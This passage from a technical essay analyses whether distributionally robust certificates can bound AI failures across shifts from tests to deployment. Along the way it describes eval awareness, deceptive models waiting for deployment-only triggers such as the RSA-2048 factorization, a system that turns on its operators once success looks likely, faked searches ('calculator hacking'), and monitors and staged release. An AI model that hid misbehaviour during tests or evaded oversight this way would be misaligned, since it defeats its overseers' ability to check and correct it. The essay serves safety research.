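Differences between the simulated and real environments caused larger forecast errors than changes in prompts did. One example is the forecast for "calculator hacking", a form of misbehaviour in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulation and the production system, which they say they have since addressed. In later work on coding agents, they gave a tool simulator the original code and records of past tool use. A model asked to pick the real continuation from a pair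 then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the simulator lacked the code and records.

All these deployments were versions of the same chat product between August 2025 and March 2026, and the main sample excluded business customers, programming interfaces and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. A simulation of one million conversations would also probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

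### Balls sized by what the data could detect

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a way to choose a ball's size without measuring any shift. They study how a decision-maker, such as a central bank, should act when its model of the economy may be wrong. Under their rule, it guards only against alternative models that are barely distinguishable from its own using the available data.

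Suppose n independent observations all came from either the baseline distribution P or an alternative Q, with equal probability. The detection-error probability is the chance that the best possible test picks the wrong distribution. It is 50% if P and Q are identical and falls as they differ more or as n grows. An alternative belongs in the ball only if this probability is above a chosen level, such as 10%.

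The Hellinger distance H turns the rule into a radius, because the detection-error probability is never more than ½(1 − H²)ⁿ. Keeping it at 10% or above therefore requires:

H ≤ √(1 − 0.2^(1/n)), or about √(1.6/n)

With 100 observations, the ball can contain no distribution at a Hellinger distance of more than 0.126 from P. With 10,000, the limit is 0.013. The shift in the shop's demand described earlier has a Hellinger distance of 0.173, so it is outside the ball after 100 days of records. With that many records, the best test for telling the original and shifted distributions apart would be wrong at most 2.4% of the time.

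The shift from tests to real use is much easier to detect. For the tests that Williams and colleagues studied, a single transcript is enough to detect it, since GPT-5.2's error rates on tests and production average about 3%. At an AUC of 0.89, the highest in *EvalDetectBench*, ten independent transcripts bring the error of the best statistical test below 10%. At the 0.83 that Needham and co-workers found, seventeen are enough. In all three cases, a ball sized by Hansen and Sargent's rule from a test suite with thousands of transcripts would exclude real use.

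The rule suits the problem it was designed for. A central bank's data come from the economy in which it will act, so the bank can reasonably ignore an alternative model that would have left clear traces in those data but didn't. Test data don't come from deployment, so the fact that the two are easy to tell apart is no reason to leave deployment out of the ball.

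## Whether greater capability, new tools and new situations can lie inside a ball

In most of the shifts measured so far, the system changed little. The prompts changed, or a similar model replaced the old one in the same chat product. Developers also make systems more capable, connect them to new tools and use them in situations that nobody foresaw. All of these are called distribution shift, but they can affect the distribution, the model or the loss, and a ball in DRO describes only changes in the distribution.

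### A more capable successor

A certificate bounds the average of ℓ(θ, z) for one fixed model θ. Replacing the model with a successor θ′ changes the loss to ℓ(θ′, z), even if P and Q stay the same. Suppose a model fails on 1% of test cases and is certified to fail on at most 5% at some radius. Its successor might fail on half of the same test cases. The old certificate does not rule this out even at radius zero, where Q equals P, so a larger radius does not help.

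If the system only answers questions, developers can run the successor on the old test cases and compute a new certificate. They can also try to extend the old one by measuring how often the two models behave differently. For losses between 0 and 1:

risk of θ′ under Q ≤ risk of θ under Q + probability under Q that the two models behave differently

Disagreement between two fixed models is a loss of 0 or 1, so the methods described earlier can bound it over a ball. This bound is useful for small updates, such as compressing a model, but not for a large gain in capability. If the old model solves 40% of a set of tasks and the new one solves 80%, they behave differently on at least 40% of the tasks. The bound on the new model's harm is then at least 40 percentage points higher than the old model's, even if the new model is harmless.

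Alternatively, developers can count the model's behaviour as part of the outcome z. A change of model is then a change of distribution, as in the KL penalty used in RLHF. But a large gain in capability is then a large shift in distribution. Suppose the old model solves a problem once in a million attempts and the new one solves it nine times in ten. The KL divergence of the new behaviour from the old is then at least 0.9·log(0.9/10⁻⁶) + 0.1·log 0.1, or about 12.1 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

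A KL ball of radius 12.1, large enough to include the new skill, also includes much else. If an event has probability p under P, conditioning P on that event gives a distribution at a KL divergence of log(1/p) from P. The ball therefore includes distributions in which an event with a probability of 5.5 in a million has become certain. The old model may have done many harmful things about that often, and the ball would include distributions in which any one of them is certain.

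In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls operating at a higher level of intelligence "a drastic shift in distribution" and expects it to open up new external options and new internal modes of thought. The external options change which outcomes can occur, so they can at least be described as a shift from P to Q, but new modes of thought change θ, and developers have to test for them again whichever ball they chose.

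Testing the successor on old cases may not be enough either, because greater capability also changes the data the model encounters. *Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy* gives the example of a reinforcement learning model that becomes more competent and reaches situations it could not reach before. An agent that always died on level two of a game has not been tested on level three. Users also give more capable models longer and more important tasks.

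### Long sequences of actions

An agent that works through a task in many steps helps to create its own data, because what it sees at each step depends on what it did before. A small change at every step can add up to a large shift in the whole sequence. For KL divergence, the chain rule gives the total:

KL for the whole sequence = the sum over steps of the average KL at that step, given everything that happened before it

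The averages are over histories drawn from Q. Suppose each step contributes 0.01 nats, about as much as moving the probability of one of two options from 50% to 57%. A sequence of 1,000 steps then has a divergence of 10 nats, and a ball of that radius contains distributions that make an event with probability 0.00005 under P certain. The table shows the worst-case probability of an event that occurs in one sequence in a million under P.

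| Steps, at 0.01 nats each | KL for the whole sequence | Worst-case probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 76% |

The total variation distance between two distributions of sequences can quickly approach its maximum of 1 as the sequences get longer. If a sequence consists of 1,000 independent choices, and the probability of one option in each choice moves from 50% to 57%, the distance between the old and new distributions of sequences is at least 0.91.

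Certifying each step separately avoids this growth but needs a stronger assumption. The distribution of the next situation must lie inside the ball after every history the agent can produce, including histories that contain its own mistakes. If the chance of failure at each step is then at most c, the chance of any failure in T steps is at most T·c. With c at one in a million, that is at most 0.1% over 1,000 steps.

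Suppose the training data are recordings of people doing a task correctly. An agent trained on them makes a mistake in one step out of 10,000, and each mistake leaves it in unfamiliar surroundings for the rest of the task. In tasks of 1,000 steps, almost 10% of attempts contain a mistake, and about 5% of all steps take place in surroundings that the recordings never show. The agent's own mistakes create this novel share of about 5%, even though its users, its tools and the rest of the world have not changed.

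### Outcomes that a new tool makes possible

Suppose developers test an assistant that can draft emails and then give it an account to send them from. A language model assigns some probability to almost any text, so during testing it might have written a command to send an email. But no mail server would have responded, and nobody would have received the message. These outcomes had probability zero under P, so the KL divergence is infinite no matter how rarely the assistant uses the account.

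The total variation distance from P is at least the share of use that involves the new tool, because that share was zero under P. If the assistant sends an email in 5% of conversations and nothing else changes, the distance is exactly 0.05. By the novel-share formula, a system with no failures under P is then certified to fail in at most 5% of conversations.

The share of cases that involve something new depends on the unit the certificate covers. Suppose an agent with ten tools receives an eleventh and picks one of the eleven at random for each of the 20 calls in a task. The new tool accounts for 9% of calls but appears in 85% of tasks. If the certificate covers whole tasks, as it must when harm comes from a combination of calls, the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at least 0.85.

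A Wasserstein ball could give a better bound, depending on the ground metric. Let u be the share of use that involves the tool and d the distance from such a use to the nearest tested behaviour. If every failure is at least a distance D from the tested behaviour, the type-1 bound on the failure rate is:

u·d / D

With u = 5%, d = 1 and D = 20, the bound is 0.25%. If harmful uses of the tool are as close to the tested behaviour as harmless ones, D is also 1 and the bound returns to 5%. The metric therefore improves on total variation only if harmful uses are farther away under it than harmless ones. To build such a metric, developers must already know which uses are harmful, which is much of what they wanted the certificate to establish. For a tool that makes payments, the amount paid might serve as a rough distance. Nobody has justified a comparable metric for a web browser or a command line.

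Developers who expect to add a tool can test the model with a simulated version of it. For an email tool, P then contains commands to send emails and plausible replies from a server, and the evaluators score each command by the harm it would have done. If the simulator reproduces what the real tool returns, the support of P includes the inputs the model would receive from the real tool.

What a system can do in its environment (its affordances) depends on its skill as well as its access to tools, so even a complete list of tools does not determine which outcomes are possible. A weak model might use a web browser only to read pages, while a stronger model with the same browser might open accounts, rent computers or hire people. A test of the weaker model would show none of these outcomes, even though both models had the same permissions.

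### Situations in which nobody has defined the loss

New situations can also change which actions are harmful. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* (2026), Plaut describes a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface holding only mugs and ingredients. When the robot is deployed, the surface also holds a vase. Nothing in the training data determines whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Developers could add vases to the training data, but Plaut argues that they cannot include every object, and that some future situations are not yet possible at the time of training.

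DRO assumes that the loss ℓ(θ, z) is known, or at least has a known bound, for every outcome in the ball. A total variation bound holds however people feel about the vase, as long as the assumed maximum loss is high enough. A Wasserstein bound depends on how fast the loss can rise as the situation changes. Network verifiers can bound how much the robot's movements change when a vase appears, but not how much people mind if it breaks, because the network doesn't contain that information.

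Two ways of measuring distance can give very different results for the same new situation, as in the simple video game CoinRun. Researchers trained an agent on levels in which a coin always lay at the far right, and by the end of training it collected the coin about 95% of the time. But the agent had learned to reach the right-hand wall, so when they moved the coin to a random place, it ignored the coin and ran to the wall, still jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies.

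A coin in the middle of a level never occurred in training, so every KL ball excludes the new levels. If a Wasserstein ball measures distance in pixels, the change is tiny because the coin covers a small part of the screen. Any valid certificate for such a ball would have to account for the agent's failure, so it would be loose even at a small radius. The mismatch between the small change in pixels and the large change in performance also seems to affect methods that look for unusual images. Plaut reports that when several sophisticated ones were used on CoinRun to decide when the agent should ask for help, they did no better than random choice.

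Systems can also cause harm together even when each stays within its own ball. Plaut puts such cases outside the usual meaning of a generalization failure, because each agent may be safe on its own. Suppose each of a hundred trading agents sells its holdings on 1% of days. If the agents act independently, the chance that they all sell on the same day is 10⁻²⁰⁰. If they are copies of one model reacting to the same news, that chance may be 1%. Each agent's own distribution is the same in both cases, so a certificate for a single agent cannot distinguish them.

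### Why a safe test differs from a useful deployment

Better tests can include more tools and more situations. One difference may remain whatever the testers do. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* (2026) describes the problem as a circle: developers cannot directly measure whether a model can tell tests from use without deploying it, and they cannot safely deploy it until they know it is not waiting for a chance to do harm. The argument for a permanent gap runs as follows:

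1. A test of a system that may be dangerous must prevent it from doing serious harm.
2. A useful deployment must let the system affect the world, which gives it at least some ability to do harm.
3. Every safe test therefore differs from every useful deployment in what the system is able to do.
4. If the system can detect this difference, it can behave well in tests and badly in use.

The gap in the third step can be expressed as a distance. Let a be the share of deployment cases in which the system could do serious harm if it tried. Under P this share is zero, so the KL divergence is infinite and the total variation distance is at least a. If a useful agent has such an opportunity in 2% of its tasks, the total variation distance is at least 0.02, however realistic the tests look.

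Yudkowsky's version for MIRI concerns training as well as testing. Developers cannot train a dangerously capable system by letting it try to kill or deceive its operators and then correcting it, because an unaligned system might succeed. They have to train it under safe conditions, and its good behaviour has to carry over to dangerous ones. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a later statement of MIRI's views, applies this to corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Corrigibility is meant to be a safety net in new contexts and at new levels of capability, so it has little value if it works only in contexts like those in training.

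Neither premise about tests and deployments is absolute. Developers let some models act on the real world during training. *Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy* gives the example of WebGPT, an OpenAI model that learned to use a web browser. Safety is a matter of degree, since a system that needs human approval for every action has less opportunity to do harm than one that works unattended. The gap between tests and deployment could therefore be narrow for weak systems, because testers can tolerate an occasional failure. It widens as the worst possible failure becomes more severe, because testers can then take fewer risks.

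The last step depends on whether the difference shows up in the model's inputs. If a test reproduced the inputs of a real deployment exactly, the model would behave the same way in both. But a model has to recognize only some real opportunities, and these can be the ones that are hardest to fake. *EIS VIII* recounts an example that Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, gave in 2019. A deceptive agent cannot tell whether it is still in training, so it behaves well until it sees something that could appear only after deployment. In Christiano's example this is the factorization of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published, so even testers who understood the agent perfectly could not show it the factors.

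Future events can serve the same purpose. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* notes that developers cannot produce some harmful inputs during training because nobody can predict future situations in complete detail.

If such a trigger appears in one deployment case out of a billion, it adds only 10⁻⁹ to the total variation distance, but the chance that it appears at least once in a billion cases is 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the trigger's probability per case would have to be below about one in a hundred billion. Establishing that limit by random sampling, at 95% confidence, would take about 300 billion cases without a trigger. The sample would also have to come from deployment, since the trigger never occurs in tests.

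### The part of the shift that reaches behaviour

One reply is that these distances measure the wrong thing. A network does not respond to everything in its input, and many differences between tests and use may have no effect on its behaviour. Let φ(z) stand for the features on which the behaviour depends. The data-processing inequality states that the features cannot shift more than the inputs did:

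D_f(φ(Q), φ(P)) ≤ D_f(Q, P)

Here φ(Q) is the distribution of the features when the inputs follow Q. Merging two outcomes replaces their density ratios with a weighted average, which cannot increase the total penalty because f is convex.

The reduction can turn an infinite divergence into a finite one. In the shop example, the few orders for ten units made the KL divergence of Q′ from P infinite. Suppose the owner cares only whether the shop runs short, so that the loss is 1 if demand exceeds two units and 0 otherwise. The probability of running short rises from 0.2 under P to 0.4 under Q′, and the KL divergence computed from these probabilities alone is 0.105. A ball of that radius around P, measured by this feature, contains the new situation.

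New tools and situations can lie inside a ball if they affect the model only through familiar features and the loss depends only on those features. The condition on the loss is easier to meet when the loss measures behaviour than when it measures harm, because the same command can be harmless in a simulation and destructive on a real server. Evaluators can avoid this problem by scoring the model's attempted actions instead of the resulting harm.

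The reply fails for a model whose behaviour depends on whether it has been deployed. If one of its features is off in every test and on in every deployment, the test and deployment feature distributions have infinite KL divergence and a total variation distance of 1. The data-processing inequality still holds, but mapping inputs to features has removed none of the shift that matters.

Probes by Nguyen and colleagues showed that current models carry at least some of this information, and classified existing tests of deception as test-like. Information inside a model may not affect what the model does, but *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* found an effect. Its method rewrites test prompts to look more like real use without changing the task. On the rewritten prompts, the models were more honest and refused more requests. People fear the opposite change from a deceptive model, but the original test results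 still did not carry over to the rewritten prompts.

Features measured in one model may also differ in the next. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a short training run meant to reduce scheming. The researchers removed all training examples that mentioned being evaluated, yet the model mentioned evaluation more often as training went on. The speaker expects this to be the default for models trained with modern reinforcement learning.

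*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* proposes a way to put an upper bound on how well a model could tell tests from deployment, without deploying it. Human experts enter environments that imitate either a test or a deployment and try to tell which they are in, with help from AI tools that the developers trust. In the imitation deployments, they have real access to the internet and a computing cluster. The developers then fine-tune a classifier on records of these attempts, in case the model can notice patterns in text that people miss. If neither the experts nor the classifier can tell the environments apart, a model of about human ability probably can't either.

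The accuracy with which the best judge of a given ability can tell tests from deployments bounds a restricted distance between them, one that counts only the differences such a judge could detect. Suppose the best judge is right 55% of the time on equal numbers of tests and deployments. That judge flags deployments 10 percentage points more often than tests. A model that detects deployment no better than the judge, and misbehaves when it classifies a case as deployment, could misbehave at most 10 percentage points more often in deployment than in tests.

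A bound of that kind could give useful reassurance about common misbehaviour. To bound the difference at one in a million, the judge's accuracy would have to be no more than 50.00005%, and measuring accuracy that precisely would take about a trillion trials. The post also acknowledges that a model might explore its environment more cleverly than the experts, and that the method is not expected to work for systems well beyond human ability. Even if the method succeeded, it would rule out only one of the strategies open to a scheming model.

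A related idea is to examine how a model produces its behaviour. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano considers a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. Usually the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a thief leaves a good fake, the picture is the same but the reason for it is different. The aim is to explain the model's normal predictions in terms of its internal workings, then check whether the same explanation applies to a new input. How unusual the input looks does not settle whether it passes this check.

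If the method worked, it might expose a model that was honest in training as a means of survival and became deceptive once deployed. When ARC published the idea, it did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and finding the explanations may be too hard computationally. The check also needs the new input, so it could stop an action during use but would not give a bound beforehand. Measuring φ(Q) likewise requires data from deployment, and without that data developers have to assume how far the features will move.

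### Generalization without a certificate

Another reply is that networks often work well on inputs that no useful certificate covers, and language models handle many tasks that their developers never tested. OpenAI compared tests with real traffic and found a total variation distance of at least 0.935 between them, yet GPT-5.2 remained usable in both. A guarantee over a ball accounts for the worst distribution within a given distance, and the real distribution need not be nearly as bad.

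*Giving AIs safe motivations*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, builds on this possibility. Developers would first make sure that an AI follows instructions on safe inputs, and then that it is not faking good behaviour to mislead them. They would still face the scientific problem of how its behaviour generalizes to dangerous inputs. Removing deception helps a great deal with this problem, because an honest model has no reason to behave worse exactly where nobody can test it. Carlsmith thinks the available methods for preventing deception could easily fail.

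Yudkowsky expects skills to generalize further than good motives. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal that leads to the right behaviour in training. The CoinRun agent fits this pattern, since it could still move through the level but pursued the wrong target. Yudkowsky's main example in the MIRI list is human evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but people invented contraception once they understood the world better.

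Christiano, however, calls natural selection a weak analogy in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), because developers can deliberately shape what they train. He prefers the analogy of breeding animals. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and obedience would probably have stayed friendly across the situations humans now meet, although their friendliness might break down far beyond present human abilities. He also thinks researchers mostly do not know yet how networks generalize in the relevant cases.

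A record of successes is weak statistical evidence that the next change will be safe. Suppose developers have changed a model or added a tool twenty times without a serious failure. Even if the next change resembles the earlier ones in every relevant way, this record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of serious failure as high as 14% per change. Millions of conversations after each change do not lower that figure, because they are all evidence about that one change.

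### One large jump or many small steps

Christiano also disputes that the shift has to be large. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that no foreseeable way of building AI requires good behaviour to carry over all at once from low to high intelligence, since developers can keep training as intelligence gradually increases. He expects weaker systems to do slightly less impressive versions of whatever the dangerous ones will do, because training constantly selects for visible results and against models that hide their abilities.

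The mathematics supports this reply when developers can collect data at every stage. If a quantity has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, moving its mean by 10 in one jump gives a KL divergence of 50, and a ball of that size contains almost anything. Moving it in twenty steps of 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.125 per step. In a ball of radius 0.125, an event with a probability of one in a million can become at most 1.5% likely. After each step, the developers can retrain the model, test it on the new data and draw a new ball around the new distribution.

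Each new certificate covers the next step only if that step is small enough, which can be confirmed only with data collected afterward. Some changes, such as the first use of a new tool, also cannot be small in KL divergence. They can be small in total variation if the tool is introduced gradually, which is part of the case for releasing systems in stages. If 0.1% of cases involve the tool, a system that never failed before is certified to fail in at most 0.1% of cases. That rate may be acceptable for wrong answers, but not for irreversible failures.

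A gradual change in capability can still lead to an abrupt change in behaviour. For example, a system might act against its operators only if it had at least a 90% chance of success. As its abilities grew, this chance might rise from 50% to 70% and then to 89% without any visible effect, and the next small increase would lead it to act. The earlier tests would all have been accurate. Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI list that a real option to overpower the operators may not appear until the system reaches a dangerous level of ability. He expects training against imitations of that option to produce patches that break later.

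Christiano agrees with this account that a catastrophe could well look like a sudden coup, that the time between weak and very strong AI systems may be short, and that developers must succeed on the first attempt that really matters. But he thinks they can learn something before that attempt, because researchers can deliberately create and study models that behave well in order to deceive. If they solve that problem, they can go on to observe the other problems. He worries that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to do this work in time.

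## Ways to keep deployment inside a certified region

Developers who cannot predict whether the deployment distribution Q will fall inside the certified region can try to make sure it does. They can restrict what the system does, introduce changes slowly, or test under conditions closer to real use. These methods still rest on assumptions about Q, but some are easier to check than whether Q lies within a radius chosen in advance.

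### Declared operating domains

Transport regulators already restrict automated systems to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as clear daylight or the streets of one city. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft rules required manufacturers to describe the domain, make a safety case and monitor their vehicles in service, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

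EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, set out a similar approach to machine learning in 2024. Its guidance covers only models that stop changing once the authorities approve them, just as a certificate covers only one fixed θ. Because experience is limited, EASA said it would not at first accept machine learning in the most safety-critical components. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain".

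A domain restricts which conditions can occur in deployment, but not how often each one does. If testers measure the failure rate in every combination of conditions, the rate under any mixture is at most the highest of these, provided that each combination looks the same in use as in testing. But ten conditions with three settings each give 59,049 combinations. Showing a failure rate below one in a million takes at least 3 million failure-free tests per combination, or about 180 billion in total.

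Domains are also hard to specify for learned systems. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that engineers usually turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. The paper studies a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. When the researchers limited the domain to a realistic range of aircraft positions and angles, only 64% of the 12,212 training images in a public dataset fell inside it.

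Dario and colleagues trained a small network on the remaining images and added three monitors that could reject an image. The table gives results for 2,212 test images. The error rates among accepted images are calculated from the researchers' figures.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% |
| Aircraft outside the permitted positions and angles | 20.5% | 19.6% |
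| Unusual brightness, colour or texture | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Unusual activity inside the network | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected almost half of the images that the network got wrong, but also 39% of those it got right. Rejecting images at random would have left the error rate at 20.2%. The monitors lowered it to 17.7%, a small improvement given that they rejected two in five images. The monitor of brightness, colour and texture caught every error on moderately blurred images, but only by rejecting every such image, including the 58% that the network got right. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the idea, and they consider these rejection rates too high for safety-critical use.

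For an AI agent, a list of permitted tools is much easier to enforce than a list of familiar situations, because ordinary software outside the model can block every other tool. Users then lose the benefits of the blocked tools. The list also doesn't prevent unfamiliar requests or new uses of the permitted tools.

### Steering towards familiar states

An agent whose actions determine which states it encounters next can try to stay in familiar ones. It has to check more than the next step, because a familiar action can lead to a state from which every continuation is unfamiliar. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, compares this to a drone that flies straight because nothing blocks its next move, and then gets too close to a tree to turn away.

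Lyapunov density models, the subject of work by Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, take the later steps into account. Let P(s, a) be the density of the training data at state s and action a. The model is:

G(s, a) = the minimum over later actions of the maximum over time of −log P(s_t, a_t)

G is the value of −log P, where P is the density, at the least familiar point on the most familiar route still open to the agent. If the agent takes only actions for which G is at most −log c, it can always continue in a way that keeps the density at c or above. To calculate G, start with G = −log P, raise G for any action whose best successor has a higher value, and repeat until nothing changes.

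If there are finitely many states and actions, the rule also keeps the agent's distribution Q inside a ball that caps its density ratio to the training distribution P. Everything the agent visits has probability at least c under P and at most 1 under Q, so the ratio is at most 1/c. If c is 1 in 10,000, failures can be at most 10,000 times as common in deployment as in the training data. The cap is loose because the agent might spend all its time in one rare but permitted state. Kang and colleagues also note that a learned model may be inaccurate even on familiar data.

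In practice, developers have to train another network to approximate G, and Kang accepts that this network can fail on unfamiliar inputs. If the training also discounts the future by a factor γ, the guaranteed density after t steps is c raised to the power γ^(−t), even if nothing else goes wrong. With c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it falls to about 0.000003 after 100 steps. Planning again at each step renews the guarantee, as long as a permitted action remains.

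Kang and colleagues tested the method on simulations of a one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and a patient's blood sugar. On several of these tasks, it did better than checking the density one step at a time. The robot fell over when the threshold was too loose. When the threshold was too strict, the robot stood still, which kept it in familiar states but didn't accomplish the task. Kang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether an agent had left the training distribution, so they counted failures such as falls.

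The theory assumes that the agent's own action determines the next state. This assumption fits a robot alone in a room better than an assistant, whose users can make new kinds of requests regardless of what the assistant did before.

### Releasing in stages

Developers can limit a shift by choosing how much of the deployment changes at once. Suppose they send 5% of cases to a new setting with distribution R and leave the rest at the original distribution P. The new distribution is 0.95P + 0.05R, so its total variation distance from P is at most 0.05, whatever R is, and the failure rate can rise by at most five percentage points. Developers don't have to forecast the shift to set the radius, because they choose the share themselves.

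After twenty such steps, every case comes from R. Total variation, Hellinger and Wasserstein distances obey the triangle inequality, so the total distance is at most the sum of the steps. In total variation, twenty steps of 0.05 add up to 1, the maximum, and the certificate around P no longer rules out any failure rate. KL divergence can exceed the sum of its steps. In the earlier example of a normal distribution whose mean moved by 10, twenty steps with a divergence of 0.125 each sum to 2.5, but the divergence between the first and last distributions is 50.

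Developers therefore have to draw a new ball at each stage, centred on that stage's data. Once R makes up 5% of cases, raising its share to 10% at most doubles the probability of any outcome, and raising it again to 15% multiplies that probability by at most 1.5. From the first stage to full deployment, the density ratio is at most 20. If the first stage covers 100,000 cases without a failure, its failure rate is at most 0.003% at 95% confidence, so the rate at full deployment is at most 0.06%.

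The first stage has no such protection. All 5,000 of its new cases might fail, so the developers must be able to survive that many failures. Sending only 0.1% of the cases to the new setting would limit the damage to 100 failures. But if none of those 100 cases fails, the developers learn only that the failure rate under R is below about 3%. If even one failure would be irreversible and unacceptable, the first stage is unsafe however small the share of new cases.

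The later stages also depend on R staying the same as its share grows. Attackers may ignore a small trial and target the system once it becomes valuable. A system could behave well until it controlled enough to succeed at something harmful. Some failures take months to appear, so a stage without visible failures may have been too short.

Aviation companies plan to increase a system's authority in stages, along with the share of cases it handles. EASA describes a progression from systems that assist people, to systems that work in teams with people, to systems that act with more autonomy. In 2026, it extended its draft guidance to the most autonomous level. Records from an assistant include the actions it suggested and what happened after a person reviewed them, but not what would have happened without that person, so each increase in authority creates outcomes that the previous stage could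 not produce.

### Tests that cover more than expected use

Developers can also widen the test distribution. Let K be the largest density ratio between use and testing. As in a ball with a capped density ratio, the failure rate can then grow by at most a factor of K:

failure rate in use ≤ K × failure rate in tests

The table shows what it takes to establish a failure rate of at most one in a million in use, at 95% confidence.

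| K | Highest acceptable failure rate in tests | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one in a million | 3 million |
| 100 | one in 100 million | 300 million |
| 1,000,000 | one in a trillion | 3 trillion |

Running 3 trillion tests at a thousand a second would take about 95 years. Reducing K by testing more of what will become common is much faster. If a new tool appears in 5% of real tasks but only 0.01% of the tests, it is 500 times more common in real use, so K is at least 500. Using the tool in 5% of the tests removes that cause of a high K. But K depends on the situation most underrepresented in the tests, which testers may not have thought of. Safe tests also have to exclude real opportunities to do serious harm, so no finite K covers those situations.

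Testers who don't know which inputs will become common could spread their tests evenly over all possible inputs. In *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024) study the worst case over all sufficiently diverse distributions on a known domain. They count a distribution as sufficiently diverse if its entropy is within γ of the maximum, which the uniform distribution attains. This gap equals the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so their set is a KL ball of radius γ centred on the uniform distribution.

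Loukas and colleagues prove that if a classifier could reach the same error rate after training on any distribution, uniform training would give the best guarantee. For a classifier with an error rate of e on uniform data, a simplified version of their bound is:

worst-case error ≤ the smaller of (γ + log 2) / log(1/e) and e + √(γ/2)

The worst case stays below 100% only if e is less than exp(−γ). This requires a very small e when real situations are a small part of what is possible. If 100 yes-or-no features describe a situation, and 50 of them always have the same value in deployment, then γ is 50·log 2, or 34.7, and exp(−γ) is about 10⁻¹⁵. A system could fail in every deployment case and still make fewer than one error in a thousand trillion uniform tests.

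The optimality theorem does not account for any tendency of a network to generalize well beyond its data, so real systems may do better than the bound. It also assumes that the domain contains everything that can happen, so the guarantee does not cover a tool that nobody included in the domain.

### Estimating failures that nobody has found

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes analysing the network itself when failures are too rare for testing. Its example is an engineering assistant that must never suggest a catastrophic action. A second network, the catastrophe detector, outputs 1 if a suggestion would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate how often the assistant and detector, combined into one network, output 1 on a chosen input distribution, even if nobody can find an input that produces a 1.

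Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if 20 quantities are all too large. If each is too large for 1% of inputs, and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low to measure by sampling. One proposed method approximates the activity of each layer by a normal distribution. It calculates each layer's mean and covariance from those of the layer before, and finally estimates the probability that the detector outputs 1.

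The method can give badly wrong estimates when it misses a dependence. In one of the center's examples, the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer recomputes it and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. The output is always 1, but treating the answers as independent coin flips gives that output a probability of 50%. When the center published the proposal, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling, which draws dangerous inputs more often than they would normally occur and then corrects for the difference.

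Accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general, so the center aims only for estimates good enough to reveal the difference between a deceptive model and an honest one. A deceptive model will probably sometimes mistake a test for an opportunity, so its estimated rate of catastrophe should be higher than an honest model's, even if both are tiny.

If this succeeded, an estimate would replace the trillions of tests in the table, but it would not be a proved bound, and K would stay the same. The Alignment Research Center accepts that, because of distribution shift, its estimates "might be highly uninformative" about catastrophes in practice. It suggests widening the input distribution by adding noise, or defining the distribution as the whole process testers use to generate attacks. Neither would catch a model that causes a catastrophe only on one particular input that the testers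 cannot produce. To cover such cases, the estimate would have to use whatever information the model has about its future inputs, and extracting that information is a separate unsolved problem.

### Tests that skilled people cannot recognize

The 2026 proposal for human testers, described earlier, uses what skilled people with AI tools can recognize to infer what a model could recognize. This works only if the people are at least as good at the task as the model, and if the imitations differ from each other in the same ways that real tests differ from real use.

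The task involves finding evidence and interpreting it. The classifier fine-tuned on the testers' records addresses the interpretation. The argument is weaker for the search, because people decide where to look before the model sees anything, and a model that noticed subtle patterns early on might look elsewhere.

The imitations do not have to be perfect. Some flaws only add noise, and others give the people an advantage, which makes the resulting bound more cautious. The dangerous flaws are those that prevent people from using a strategy in the imitation that a model could use in a real deployment.

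Human experts are expensive, so the proposal begins with cheaper judges. One is a classifier that is given only the prompt, and another is given records of a weaker model that the developers have already released. If either judge can recognize the tests, the developers need better ones. A stronger model that explores its surroundings might still recognize tests that both judges miss. Even the full method would miss a model that adopts a harmful character at random during deployment, without working out whether it is being tested.

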